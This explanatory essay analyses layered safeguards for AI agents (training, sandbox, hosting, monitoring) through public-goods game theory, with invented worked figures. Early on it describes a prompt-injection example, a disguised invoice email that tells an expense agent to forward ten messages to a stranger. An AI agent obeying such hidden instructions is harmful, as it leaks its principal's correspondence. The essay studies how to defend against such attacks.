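# Layered AI safeguards: do they add up, or are they only as strong as the weakest layer?

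## What are the layers, and who runs each of them?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. It plans a step, acts through other software, takes in the result and repeats until the task is finished. An agent can send messages, move money and change files, so its errors do damage directly. The companies that build and operate agents therefore use several safeguards. A layer is one place where someone can prevent or stop such damage. The layers are the model's training, the tools and the sandbox (a sealed-off computing space that limits what the agent can touch), the hosting service, and the monitoring of what the agent does.

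Different organisations often run these layers. Each pays for its own precautions, but all of them benefit from a safe system, so making an agent safe is an economic problem as well as an engineering one.

### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from the company that makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four components. The model is the product of training and supplies the reasoning. The harness is the instructions and guardrails the model operates under, such as a rule to flag any expense above $100. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or expense software. Without them, the model can read a receipt but not file it. The environment is the product and machine the agent runs in, and the files, websites and systems it can reach. The same agent has access to different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone.

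An agent's four components don't match the layers one to one, because the layers are defined by where someone can stop the agent doing harm. The model corresponds to the training layer. The harness, the tools and any part of the environment that confines the agent belong to the tools-and-sandbox layer. The rest of the environment (servers, networks, accounts) belongs to the hosting layer. Monitoring has no matching component because it is work that people and programs do on an agent already running. Anthropic still counts monitoring among its defences, along with training and attacks by outside testers, and warns that even together these are no guarantee. A well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness or a tool with too many permissions.

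### One agent, four companies

A firm might buy an agent to read its employees' email, find receipts and file expense claims. A model developer trained the model. A tool builder wrote the harness, the connections to the mailbox and the expense system, and the sandbox. A host runs the agent on its servers. A monitoring operator watches the record of the agent's actions and can stop the agent.

Different organisations commonly run different layers of the same AI product. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm whose customer-service chatbot uses one organisation's model, another's hosting and a third's guardrails. HubSpot's Breeze agents are a similar real example. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models and uses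 a separate product called PurpleLlama as a protective layer, while business customers fill in the templates that define each agent. By contrast, OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it, though even OpenAI has limited control over outside tools.

Suppose the firm receives an email disguised as a hotel invoice, with a hidden line telling the agent to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. This is a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in content the agent has to process. Any of the four companies could stop it. Training may have taught the model to disregard such lines. If the model complies anyway, the tool builder may have given the agent no permission to forward mail, or may require an employee's approval first. The host may block traffic to unknown addresses. If all of that fails, the monitoring operator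 may notice an expense agent sending out emails and shut it down, perhaps after three messages have gone out instead of ten.

| Party | What effort means | What it costs | What the party loses in an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training against hidden instructions; paying outsiders to attack the model | Research time and computing; a model that stops to ask more often | Reputation in every product that uses the model; lawsuits and regulators' attention |
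| Tool builder | Narrow permissions, approval steps, a tight sandbox | Engineering time; a slower and more irritating product | This client, probably others, and any damages its contract provides for |
| Host | Separating customers from one another; restricting outgoing traffic; repairing flaws | Staff and equipment; complaints when it blocks legitimate traffic | Little, unless the breach spreads to other customers |
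| Monitoring operator | Complete records, fast review of alerts, authority to halt the agent | Analysts' wages; interruptions from false alarms | The monitoring contract and its credibility |

The drawbacks of approval steps are easy to underrate. Anthropic reports that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the repeated requests. A tool builder that adds another confirmation box may therefore annoy the client without making anyone safer.

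The firm is a fifth party. It decides which mailboxes to connect and which permissions to grant, and the stolen correspondence belongs to it. Of the five parties, it is the least able to inspect what the others have done.

### Why a company might hold back

The safe operation of the expense agent is a public good for the four companies, because they all benefit from it no matter who paid for it. If the host blocks the stolen messages, the model developer avoids embarrassing press coverage without having spent anything. Each company is therefore tempted to free ride, which means contributing little because the others already provide the benefit.

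To illustrate the temptation with invented figures, suppose that proper effort costs each of the four companies $3,000 a month, and that each company making the effort lowers the expected accident losses of all four by $2,000 apiece. One company's effort is worth making for the group, because it saves $8,000 and costs $3,000, but that company gets only $2,000 of the savings and ends up $1,000 worse off. If all four make the effort, each saves $8,000, pays $3,000 and comes out $5,000 ahead. Any one of them could do better by stopping, because the other three's efforts would still save it $6,000 and it would pay nothing. The same reasoning holds for every company whatever the others do, so all four stop and none of them gains anything.

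That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no company can gain by changing only its own choice. All four companies would prefer the outcome in which everyone makes the effort, but that outcome is not an equilibrium, so a promise to stick to it would do little without enforcement.

The problem changes if attackers always find the neglected layer. Effort still costs each company $3,000, but now each saves $8,000 if all four make the effort and nothing otherwise. Full effort again leaves each company $5,000 ahead, and it is now a Nash equilibrium, because a company that stops loses its own $8,000 saving along with everyone else's. No effort at all is also an equilibrium, because a company that starts alone pays $3,000 and gets nothing for it. Every company is better off with full effort than with none. If they settle on none anyway, that is a coordination failure, caused less by greed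 than by each company expecting the others to hold back.

The two examples have the same costs and the same rewards for full effort, and differ only in how the efforts combine. Debate about AI safety tends to assume the first kind of problem. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, observes that safety benefits everyone while a developer that slows down to invest in it loses ground to competitors, and concludes that voluntary action will fall short. This free-riding argument may well be right about rivals racing to release models, but it is less clear that it also describes four suppliers of a single agent.

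### Who should answer for a security failure?

Companies would be less tempted to leave the prevention of an accident to someone else if everyone agreed which company was responsible for it. The largest recent attempt to find out what specialists think is a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

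Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 to 5 across nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI systems received 2 to 3. Companies that supply computing and data, including the expense agent's host, received comparatively low ratings. Security flaws in AI systems were one of the 24 risks, and 103 of the experts claimed expertise in them. The prevailing opinion there also seems to have put the primary responsibility on model developers, since one panellist objected that this "consensus view" does not reflect reality. The panellist argued that the vulnerability lies in the whole system, not the model, that no one should expect a system to secure itself, and that the duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use. On this view, a model developer that also sells its model as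 a running service would carry the duty as a deployer.

Another panellist argued that a language model processes all its input in the same way, whether it comes from an administrator or a user, so protection has to come from external safeguards, which make errors of their own. This is too strong if it means that training achieves nothing, since developers do train models to recognise injections. But it is a fair reason to doubt that the model developer could provide all the protection, even if everyone agreed that it should.

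The ratings need careful interpretation. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a blend of obligation, capability and causal influence, and collected one score for all three, so a high score may mean that an actor ought to fix a problem or merely that it could. They think most of the disagreement about responsibility is normative, meaning that more data would not settle it. Only nine panellists reported working for a frontier AI company, and none of the seven categories corresponds to a monitoring operator.

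The expert panel also judged users and the affected public most vulnerable to harm and infrastructure providers least vulnerable, although security flaws were among the few risks from which it did not consider the providers well insulated. *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a slide presentation by Thompson, one of the study's authors, labels the combination of high responsibility and low vulnerability "Underinvestment?". The study did not measure spending, so underinvestment remains an open question. Still, the worked examples above simplify by assuming equal losses, and companies with less to lose have less reason to take care.

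Lawyers who study the supply chain are more sceptical of naming one party. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that no single actor fully understands the system or controls the whole chain. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, and are often smaller and less technically able. Users understand their own business best but may never hear of weaknesses found further up the chain, some of which are kept confidential. Other risks have not been noticed by anyone, or arise only when separate components interact. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user, such as a bank, primarily responsible and add duties for the others in proportion to what each contributes, knows and controls. The Delphi panel placed the main responsibility almost at the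 opposite end of the chain. Microsoft, which sells both AI models and hosting, funded the work, though the authors take responsibility for its views.

Interactions between components are the hardest part to assign to anyone. Neumann and Singh note that one component can weaken another's safety measures, as when two parties give the model contradictory instructions. They also imagine a workplace chatbot that receives the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress. Every component may have worked as its owner intended. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often such problems occur.

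In practice, AI vendors decide for themselves what they are responsible for. According to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), whose author's company looks for security flaws, vendors "almost universally" answered the company's reports by saying the problem was not theirs. They accepted responsibility for the model but treated prompt injection and browser weaknesses as out of scope. This is one interested party's account and does not show that vendors generally turn away reports. Of the 30 agents surveyed by Staufer and colleagues, 18 have a programme for receiving or rewarding vulnerability reports.

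### What developers disclose

A company deciding how much care to take would like to know how much care the others are taking, but it can learn rather little from public documents. Staufer and colleagues searched for information available up to 31 December 2025 on the 30 agents in their study and found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Information was missing most often for agents that businesses configure for their own workflows, such as the expense agent, where 66 percent of the entries were empty, compared with 44 percent for chat products.

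Every layer has gaps. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety testing results, and only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Nine agents had documented sandboxing or similar isolation. Seven of the 13 business platforms documented guardrails that customers could set up but no containment, which leaves part of the tool builder's job to the customer. The nearest evidence on hosting is certification under general information-security standards, which most of the products had, but these certificates cover how a company handles data and provide little evidence of how an agent behaves. Twelve agents gave users no way to monitor activity, or only a notice when they reached a usage limit.

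An empty entry means that the researchers found no public information, so the safeguard may still exist. Only four developers sent substantive comments when invited to correct the record. The researchers also looked for evidence about each agent specifically, so an entry may be blank even if the developer tested the underlying model thoroughly. Still, the companies behind the expense agent would find it hard to rely on undisclosed safeguards or testing. A contract may entitle them to see more than the public does, but Staufer and colleagues note that with business platforms, neither the platform provider nor the customer can fully see what the other has contributed.

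Suppose the model developer suspects that the tool builder has let the agent forward any message to anyone. The developer could spend more on training the model to resist hidden instructions, or decide that the money would be wasted. The right choice depends on whether the system's safety is determined by the total of the four parties' efforts, the lowest effort, the highest, or some mixture.

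## How does the way efforts combine change what each party will do?

Economists call the function that turns separate efforts into shared safety an aggregation rule, and for a long time they usually assumed it was addition. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other rules. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) retells one of his examples, in which a dike surrounds a circular island. The sea comes in where the dike is lowest, so the height of the lowest stretch determines how safe all the islanders are.

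In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates three rules for combining efforts with the defense of a city. Under summation, one wall protects the city, and its strength depends on the builders' total work. Under the weakest-link rule, the wall varies in height, and attackers climb over its lowest point. Under the best-shot rule, the city has several walls, and only the highest matters. Varian adds that many real systems mix these rules.

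### A model with four parties

In Varian's model each party makes one decision. Party i chooses an effort xᵢ and pays cᵢ for each unit of it. The efforts combine into a single quantity F, which is their sum, their minimum or their maximum. P(F) is the probability that the system works, and it rises with F by smaller and smaller steps. A working system is worth vᵢ to party i, so the party's expected payoff is

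vᵢ P(F) − cᵢ xᵢ

All the parties choose at the same time, and they know one another's values and costs.

The four companies behind the expense agent are an example, again with invented figures, now in thousands of dollars a month. A working system is worth 100 to the model developer, 40 to the monitoring operator, 20 to the tool builder and 10 to the host. A unit of effort costs each of them 5. Let P(F) = 1 − e^(−F). Without any effort the system is certain to fail, and each unit of F removes about 63 percent of the remaining chance of failure.

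If only one party's effort counted, a little more effort at level x would bring that party vᵢ e^(−x) per unit. The party would keep adding effort until this gain fell to the cost of 5, at x = ln(vᵢ/5), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Party | Value of a working system | Effort it would choose on its own | Reliability at that effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 100 | ln 20 = 3.00 | 95% |
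| Monitoring operator | 40 | ln 8 = 2.08 | 87.5% |
| Tool builder | 20 | ln 4 = 1.39 | 75% |
| Host | 10 | ln 2 = 0.69 | 50% |

The aggregation rule determines which row of this table the whole group ends up with.

### If efforts add up

Under summation, each party wants the total to reach its own figure in the table, whoever supplies it. The developer gains by adding more until the total reaches 3.00. At that point, another unit would be worth about 2 to the monitoring operator, 1 to the tool builder and 0.5 to the host, but would cost any of them 5. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the developer supplies all 3.00 units, the other three supply nothing, and the system works 95 percent of the time. Varian's general result is that the party with the highest ratio of value to cost determines reliability, while everyone else free rides.

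The group does best when effort is added until 170e^(−F) = 5, because the four companies together value a working system at 170. That gives F = ln 34 = 3.53 and a reliability of 97 percent. The developer stops earlier because it gets none of the 70 that the others stand to gain. Free riding burdens the developer in this example but reduces safety only slightly, and after costs the group is left with 146.5 in equilibrium, compared with 147.4 at the optimum.

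It does more harm when nobody has a large stake. If the same 170 is split into four equal values of 42.5, the equilibrium total falls to ln 8.5 = 2.14 and reliability falls to 88 percent, while optimal reliability stays at 97 percent. Varian shows that adding more identical parties leaves the equilibrium total unchanged, although the optimal total rises with every newcomer who benefits.

The work may also fall to a party with higher costs. Suppose the monitoring operator's cost per unit of effort were 3 instead of 5. Its ratio of value to cost would be about 13, still below the developer's 20, so the developer would continue to supply all the effort at a higher cost per unit.

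This all-or-nothing division of labour arises because each unit of effort costs a party the same amount. If each extra unit cost more than the last, several parties could share the work, but they would still be tempted to leave it to others.

Some recent models of AI supply chains also let efforts add up. In Tsoy (2026), *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a provider of a language model and the competing firms that build on it both pay for safety training. A firm's own training data counts in full towards the safety of its product, and the provider's data counts for less because it is less relevant to the firm's task. The provider may do too little, because the firms bear the cost of accidents and it profits from a safer model only through the access fees it negotiates, which return only part of the benefit. An extension in which the provider is liable for accidents works similarly.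 Competition pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a developer has a similar incentive to do too little when a regulator sets a weak safety standard for downstream firms alone, since the developer can then leave the work to them.

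### If only the lowest effort counts

Under the weakest-link rule, a party that exceeds the lowest effort among the others wastes the extra effort. A party also has no reason to exceed the level it would choose on its own. Each party therefore matches the lowest effort among the others, up to its own figure in the table, so no party will exceed the smallest of those figures, the host's 0.69.

Any level of effort from 0 to 0.69 is an equilibrium if all four companies choose it. At 0.5, a company that raises its effort alone spends more without making the system safer. If the host cuts its effort slightly, it saves 5 per unit but loses about 6.1 per unit in safety, and the other three would lose still more by cutting theirs, so no company has a reason to change. The same reasoning holds at 0.2, and at zero, where there is no effort to cut. Even at 0.69, the system works only half the time.

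At the optimum all four efforts are equal, because any effort above the minimum is wasted. Raising F by one unit takes one more unit of effort from each party and costs 20 in total, so the optimum satisfies 170e^(−F) = 20. That gives F = ln 8.5 = 2.14 and a reliability of 88 percent. Reliability is lower than the 97 percent under summation only because each unit of F costs more.

| | No effort | Everyone at 0.69 | Everyone at 2.14 |
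|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0% | 50% | 88% |
| Developer's payoff | 0 | 46.5 | 77.5 |
| Monitoring operator's payoff | 0 | 16.5 | 24.6 |
| Tool builder's payoff | 0 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Host's payoff | 0 | 1.5 | −1.9 |
| Group's total | 0 | 71.1 | 107.2 |

### Coordination and conflict

Two different problems separate no effort from the optimum. Up to an effort level of 0.69, the problem is coordination. All four parties gain from each increase, and once they are all at 0.69, none wants to change its effort. If they are stuck at 0.2, the obstacle is strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the others will do. A credible assurance that all the others will raise their effort to 0.69 would be enough to get each party to do the same.

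Beyond an effort level of 0.69, the companies' interests conflict. The host loses from every further increase, however sure it is of the others. Past 1.39 the tool builder would also prefer to stop, and past 2.08 so would the monitoring operator. At the optimum of 2.14, only the developer would still want more, and the host is worse off than with no safety at all. Reassuring the host about the others therefore wouldn't persuade it to go that far, so someone would have to pay or compel it. The developer could pay out of its gain, since moving from 0.69 to 2.14 earns it 31 and loses the host 3.4. But the arrangement would have to be binding, because the host would otherwise be better off returning to 0.69 as soon as it had been paid.

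Hirshleifer (1985) made this distinction himself in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to a faulty diagram in his 1983 article. For two people, the corrected diagram shows a range of equilibria that ends at the highest level the less willing person would choose. Above that is a range he compares to a "contract curve", where one person can gain only at the other's expense. The efficient point is in this upper range.

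The conflict disappears when the parties are identical. With four equal values of 42.5, each company would choose ln 8.5 = 2.14 on its own, which is also the optimum. Varian proves that this holds for any number of identical parties. The best weakest-link equilibrium is then also the best outcome for the group, though the parties may still not reach it.

Equality between the parties therefore has opposite effects under the two rules. Splitting the 170 evenly lowers equilibrium reliability from 95 to 88 percent if efforts add up, but raises the best attainable equilibrium from 50 to 88 percent if only the lowest effort counts. One company with a great deal to lose can protect everybody when efforts add up, but can do almost nothing alone when only the lowest effort counts.

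The same reversal appears when a new party joins or effort becomes cheaper. Suppose a fifth supplier joins that values a working system at only 6. Under summation, it free rides like the others and reliability stays at 95 percent. Under the weakest-link rule, it would exert effort of at most ln 1.2 = 0.18, so reliability in the best equilibrium drops to 17 percent. Varian makes the more general point that when parties' costs vary at random, a larger group is more likely to include one with unusually low costs, which helps if efforts add up, and one with unusually high costs, which hurts if the minimum counts. Without the fifth supplier, halving the host's cost of effort would raise reliability in the best weakest-link equilibrium from 50 to 75 percent, while halving the developer's would not change it.

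Varian considers the best equilibrium the natural one to expect, since everybody prefers it to the others. In his model, the parties do reach it if they act in turn and can see earlier choices. If they choose simultaneously, that they will reach it is an assumption about how people behave, and Cornes and Hartley (2006) note in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games* that experiments have given this assumption only qualified support.

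### When costs are private

So far we have assumed that each company knows what effort costs the others. Real suppliers mostly don't know this, and there is little public information on agent safety to help them estimate it. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) studies a weakest-link game in which each party knows its own cost but only the probabilities of the others' possible costs.

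A party's extra effort improves safety only if all the others do at least as much. In equilibria where parties with lower costs always make more effort, each party raises its effort until the benefit of another unit, multiplied by the probability that all the others do at least as much, equals its unit cost. In one case of the model, two parties have unit costs between 0 and 1, and neither knows the other's. The probability that a party's cost is below c is √c, and a safety level of G is worth G − G²/2 to each. A party with a cost of 0.25 would choose an effort of 0.75 if it could rely on its partner to match it. But the probability that its partner's cost is 0.25 or less is only one half, so it chooses 0.5. The average safety level is one third, compared with one half if the parties knew each other's costs and played the best equilibrium.

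Even the best equilibrium now falls short, although no party is confused or bears any ill will. Each party holds back a little because the others might have good reason to do so.

Talking can eliminate the whole loss from private information if the parties can reveal their exact costs before choosing. Honesty is then an equilibrium, because a party that exaggerated its costs would only pull the common level below the one it wanted. But if the parties can announce only that their circumstances are favourable or unfavourable, each would like to announce "favourable" to encourage the others, so nobody has reason to believe it. For the expense agent, this suggests that a general statement of commitment to safety is much less useful than detailed information on what each safeguard costs to run, though companies may have commercial or security reasons for keeping that information to themselves.

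Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, add that all parties benefit when any one party's costs are likely to fall. This is more hopeful than the case of known costs, where only the weakest party's costs matter. When costs are uncertain, any party might turn out to be the weakest, so the prospect of lower costs for one makes the others more willing to act. They also qualify the advantage of having similar parties, because making parties more alike can sometimes lower everyone's payoff.

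### If only the highest effort counts

Varian treats the best-shot rule as equivalent to summation, with the developer supplying an effort of 3.00 and the others supplying none. That is an equilibrium, but Cornes and Hartley show that a best-shot game can have several, each with a different party making all the effort.

Under the best-shot rule, where only the highest single effort counts, the example has two stable outcomes, in which either the developer or the monitoring operator supplies all the effort. Suppose the operator alone supplies its 2.08 units, for a reliability of 87.5 percent. Under summation, the developer would raise the total to 3.00, at a cost of about 4.6 for a benefit of 7.5. Under the best-shot rule, it would have to supply all 3.00 units itself, at a cost of 15.0 for the same benefit, so it supplies nothing. The tool builder acting alone is not a stable outcome, because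 its 1.39 units would leave the developer with a payoff of 75, and the developer can get 80 by supplying 3.00 units itself.

The developer prefers the equilibrium in which the monitoring operator makes the effort, and the monitoring operator prefers the one in which the developer does. This is a game of Chicken, in which each side hopes the other will give way and both suffer if neither does. Hausken (2002) finds the same pattern in reliability engineering. Systems in which every part must work often produce coordination games. Systems in which one working part is enough tend to produce Chicken or a close relative. Systems in which efforts add up produce the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone holds back although all would gain if nobody did.

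### Rules in between

Few dikes or computer systems follow one of these rules exactly. Sandler and other economists use the term "weaker link" for cases in which adding to the smallest effort helps most, but larger efforts still add something. Arce and Sandler's examples include protection against computer viruses on a network. In "better shot" cases, adding to the largest effort helps most, but smaller efforts still contribute, as when a second vaccine does some good after the best one.

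Hirshleifer's correction contains a simple formula for cases between summation and the weakest link. The formula ranks the efforts from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up. If every weight is 1, the result is summation. If the smallest effort has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, the result is the weakest link. Weights that decline from the smallest effort to the largest give the cases in between.

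Cornes and Hartley use a smoother formula, known as CES (for constant elasticity of substitution). In its plainest version,

F = (x₁^r + x₂^r + … + xₙ^r)^(1/r)

The number r measures how well one effort can replace another. When r = 1, the formula adds the efforts. As r falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the smallest effort, and as r grows without limit, it approaches the largest. When r is above 1, there may be several equilibria. Under the preferences studied in the paper, these are the same as in the best-shot game once r is large enough.

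When r is below 1, the long range of weakest-link equilibria disappears and exactly one equilibrium with a positive level of safety remains. (If r is negative, there is also an equilibrium in which no one makes any effort, since F is zero whenever one party does nothing.) As the rule gets closer to a true minimum, the equilibrium with positive safety generally doesn't approach the best weakest-link outcome. In one of Cornes and Hartley's examples, four identical parties each divide a budget of 100 between safety and private spending, giving the two equal weight. Each contributes 50 in the best weakest-link equilibrium, but under the smooth rule each party's equilibrium contribution approaches 20 as the rule nears a minimum.

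The same method gives an even worse result for the expense agent. When the rule is close to the minimum rule, one more unit from each of the four companies raises F by one unit, so the separate effects of their four units must add up to one. Each company pays 5 for a fraction of a unit of safety, and it breaks even on its last unit when that fraction equals 5e^F/vᵢ. The four fractions add up to 0.925e^F, which equals one at F = 0.08. Reliability is then less than 8 percent, compared with 50 percent in the best equilibrium of the exact minimum rule.

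The exact minimum rule can sustain a common effort level of 0.69 because a company that cuts back from that level reduces safety by the full amount of the cut. If the other companies' efforts can make up for part of the cut, a company loses a little less safety by cutting back, so it does, the others follow, and the process repeats. How much this matters in practice is uncertain. When the rule is very close to a true minimum, each small cut gains a company almost nothing, and it might not bother.

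Arce and Sandler show in a smaller game that the equilibria depend on how quickly the benefits level off. Two parties each choose 0, 1 or 2 units, at a cost of 2 per unit. With one set of benefits, the game has seven equilibria. In three of them the parties contribute equally, in two one party contributes one unit and the other nothing, and in the last two one party contributes two units and the other one. With benefits that level off faster, the only equilibria are those in which one party contributes one unit and the other nothing. The contributor then earns 1 and the free rider 3, though each would earn 4 if both contributed two units. Both versions are weaker-link games, so we can't tell from that label alone whether the parties face a coordination problem or a temptation to free ride.

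### Can an extra safeguard make things worse?

Engineers often add a second check in case the first one fails. Suppose each check misses an error with probability e^(−x), where x is the effort behind it, and the checks fail independently. Two checks then both miss with probability e^(−x₁) × e^(−x₂), which is e^(−(x₁ + x₂)). Redundant safeguards like these therefore follow the summation rule, even though either check could catch the error alone, and each party has an incentive to free ride on the other's effort.

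*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models a team whose members all watch for the same error. If everybody misses it, the system crashes and every member is penalized. In a larger team, each member's attention is less likely to be what prevents a crash, so each watches less carefully. Cheng shows that enlarging the team therefore makes crashes rarer only if each further percentage cut in a member's own miss rate takes more effort than the last (formally, if the elasticity of the marginal cost of watching is greater than 1).

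With the costs used so far, every halving of the miss rate costs the same, and the two effects cancel exactly. If the penalty is 42.5 per member, a unit of effort costs 5, and an error is certain to arise, a single watcher misses the error 12 percent of the time. Two watchers each miss it 34 percent of the time, and four each miss it 59 percent of the time, but in both cases the system still crashes 12 percent of the time.

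With other effort curves, adding a second watcher can make crashes less or more common. Let m be a member's miss rate and the penalty be 100. If the effort of watching is 1/m − 1, each halving of the miss rate takes more effort than the last, and a second watcher reduces crashes from 10 percent to about 5 percent. If the effort is 40(1 − √m), each halving takes less effort than the last, and a second watcher increases crashes from 4 percent to 12 percent.

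Cheng's result concerns the equilibrium in which all members make the same effort. The last example also has an equilibrium in which one member watches as carefully as if alone and the other doesn't watch at all. Crashes then stay at 4 percent, so the second watcher neither helps nor hurts. The harm comes from two people each partly relying on the other, which a manager could prevent by making one of them responsible for the job.

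## Which rule fits a stack of AI safeguards?

The right rule depends on how the harm gets through. The summation rule fits two people who watch for the same error because the error has to get past both of them. But harm from an AI agent doesn't always have to get past every layer, and different layers sometimes make the same mistakes.

As before, layer i with effort xᵢ misses a share e^(−xᵢ) of the harmful actions that reach it, so every extra 0.69 units of effort halves that share. Suppose the expense agent's layers perform as follows, again with invented figures.

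| Layer | Miss rate | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 30% | 1.20 |
| Tools and sandbox | 40% | 0.92 |
| Hosting | 50% | 0.69 |
| Monitoring | 25% | 1.39 |

### Harm that has to pass every layer

The hidden line in the hotel invoice does damage only if the model obeys it, the tools allow the message, the host lets the traffic out and the monitoring operator fails to step in. If the layers' errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by another, the miss rates multiply. The joint miss rate is then 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25, or 1.5 percent. It can also be written as e^(−(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)), so only the total effort matters, as with two watchers. This is the summation rule. Halving the miss rate of any layer, weak or strong, halves the number of attacks that succeed. One layer can also replace another. The firm could cancel its monitoring contract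 and be no less safe if the developer cut training's miss rate from 30 to 7.5 percent.

### Harm that needs only one failure

Layers can also guard different things. The tool builder may hold the password to the mailbox, the host stores the files, the monitoring operator keeps logs containing quotes from the emails, and the model may repeat to the wrong person what it has read. If a leak at any one of these points exposes the correspondence, the system is safe only when all four layers hold. If each layer's chance of failing is its miss rate in the table, the probability that all four hold is 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.75, or about 16 percent.

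The weakest layer alone holds 50 percent of the time, so the minimum rule predicts the same for the whole system. That is too high by a factor of about three, because the product of the layers' success rates is always below the lowest rate unless all the other layers are perfect. The rule is nearly right when one layer is much worse than the rest. If the other three each failed only 1 percent of the time, the system would hold 48.5 percent of the time. For any given weakest layer, the rule is furthest off when the others are just as weak. Four layers that each hold 90 percent of the time make a system that holds only 66 percent of the time. The error is limited, however, because the system's failure rate can't exceed the sum of the four layers' failure rates, and so can't be more than four times the worst of them.

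The product also creates different incentives than a true minimum would. Halving training's misses raises the system's success rate from 16 to 19 percent, even though hosting remains the weakest layer. Halving hosting's misses raises it to 24 percent. Improving the weakest layer helps most, but improving the others still helps a little, so this is a weaker-link case in Sandler's sense.

### Layers that miss the same cases

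If all harmful actions can be ranked from the most obvious to the best disguised, and each layer catches everything up to some point in the ranking, then the strictest layer catches everything the others catch. The other layers add nothing, so the joint miss rate equals the lowest single miss rate, monitoring's 25 percent. That is e^(−1.39), where 1.39 is the highest of the four efforts, so this is the best-shot rule.

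Something close to this could happen if the tool builder, the host and the monitoring operator all licensed the same detection program and set its alarm at different levels. Real layers that face the same attack probably overlap partly in what they miss, which would put the joint miss rate between 1.5 and 25 percent. The rate could fall below 1.5 percent if the companies designed each layer to catch what the others miss. Finding the rate for a particular stack requires measuring it.

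### Reliability structures as games

Engineers call a system "series" if it works only when every part works, and "parallel" if one working part is enough. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory* (Hausken, 2002) assigns each part to a different player, who chooses whether to pay a fixed cost. The part always works if the player pays and never works otherwise.

A two-player example shows why each structure produces a different game. Suppose a part costs 6 and a working system is worth 10 to each player. For summation, each part a player buys is instead worth 5 to each player.

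| Structure | Both pay | Only one pays | Neither pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 4 each | Payer −6, other 0 | 0 each |
| Parallel | 4 each | Payer 4, other 10 | 0 each |
| Summation | 4 each | Payer −1, other 5 | 0 each |

The series row is a coordination game, the parallel row is Chicken and the summation row is the prisoner's dilemma.

The parallel system follows the best-shot rule here because a part that someone has paid for never fails, so a second one adds nothing. Real safeguards do fail, and if they fail independently, a second one catches some of what the first missed. Parallel protection can therefore follow either the best-shot rule or the summation rule, and describing two safeguards as redundant doesn't specify which.

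In a laboratory experiment, Makino, Akai and colleagues (2021) compared the series and parallel structures using parts that can fail (*Effect of disclosing the relation between effort and unit reliability on system reliability*). They recruited 36 students for each structure and randomly re-paired them every round. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or spend on maintaining one part, and earned 25 more if the pair avoided an accident. A part worked 20 percent of the time with no maintenance, 60 percent with two tokens and 90 percent with six.

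Students who knew these figures spent an average of 4.78 tokens in the series system, which worked 49 percent of the time. In the parallel system they spent about half as much, 2.45 tokens, and it worked 78 percent of the time. The series pairs fell well short of their better equilibrium, in which both students spend six tokens and the system works 81 percent of the time.

In 30 earlier rounds, the students didn't know how reliability depended on spending. The series pairs spent more in those rounds, 5.43 tokens on average, but their systems worked only 31 percent of the time. Makino and colleagues attribute this to uneven spending, since one low contribution can make a whole series system unreliable. The informed rounds always came second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. But reliability was only 28 percent in the last ten uninformed rounds, when the students had already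 had plenty of practice.

### Interdependent security

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, study whether a company in a series system should pay for precautions if the others take none. Their example is two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. A bomb can come aboard at an airline's own check-in or in a bag transferred from the other airline, and there is no time to inspect transferred bags. Screening costs 185 and a bomb costs the airline 1,000. The probability of a bomb from the airline's own check-in is 0.2 if it doesn't screen, and the probability of one from a partner that doesn't screen is 0.1.

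If the partner screens its bags, screening removes an expected loss of 200 and is worth its price of 185. If the partner doesn't, screening reduces the expected loss from 280 to 100, with the remaining 100 coming from transferred bags. That saves only 180, which is less than screening costs. The saving is smaller because a plane can be destroyed only once, so keeping out one bomb makes no difference on a flight that another bomb would have destroyed anyway. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both airlines screen at a cost of 185 each and one where neither screens, at an expected cost of 280 each.

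This is the product rule, since a flight is safe only if neither source brings a bomb aboard. It can give very different results from the minimum rule, under which a lone effort achieves nothing. Here, an airline that screens alone still saves 180. Any precaution that costs less than 180 is therefore worth buying whatever the partner does, and only precautions costing between 180 and 200 create a coordination problem.

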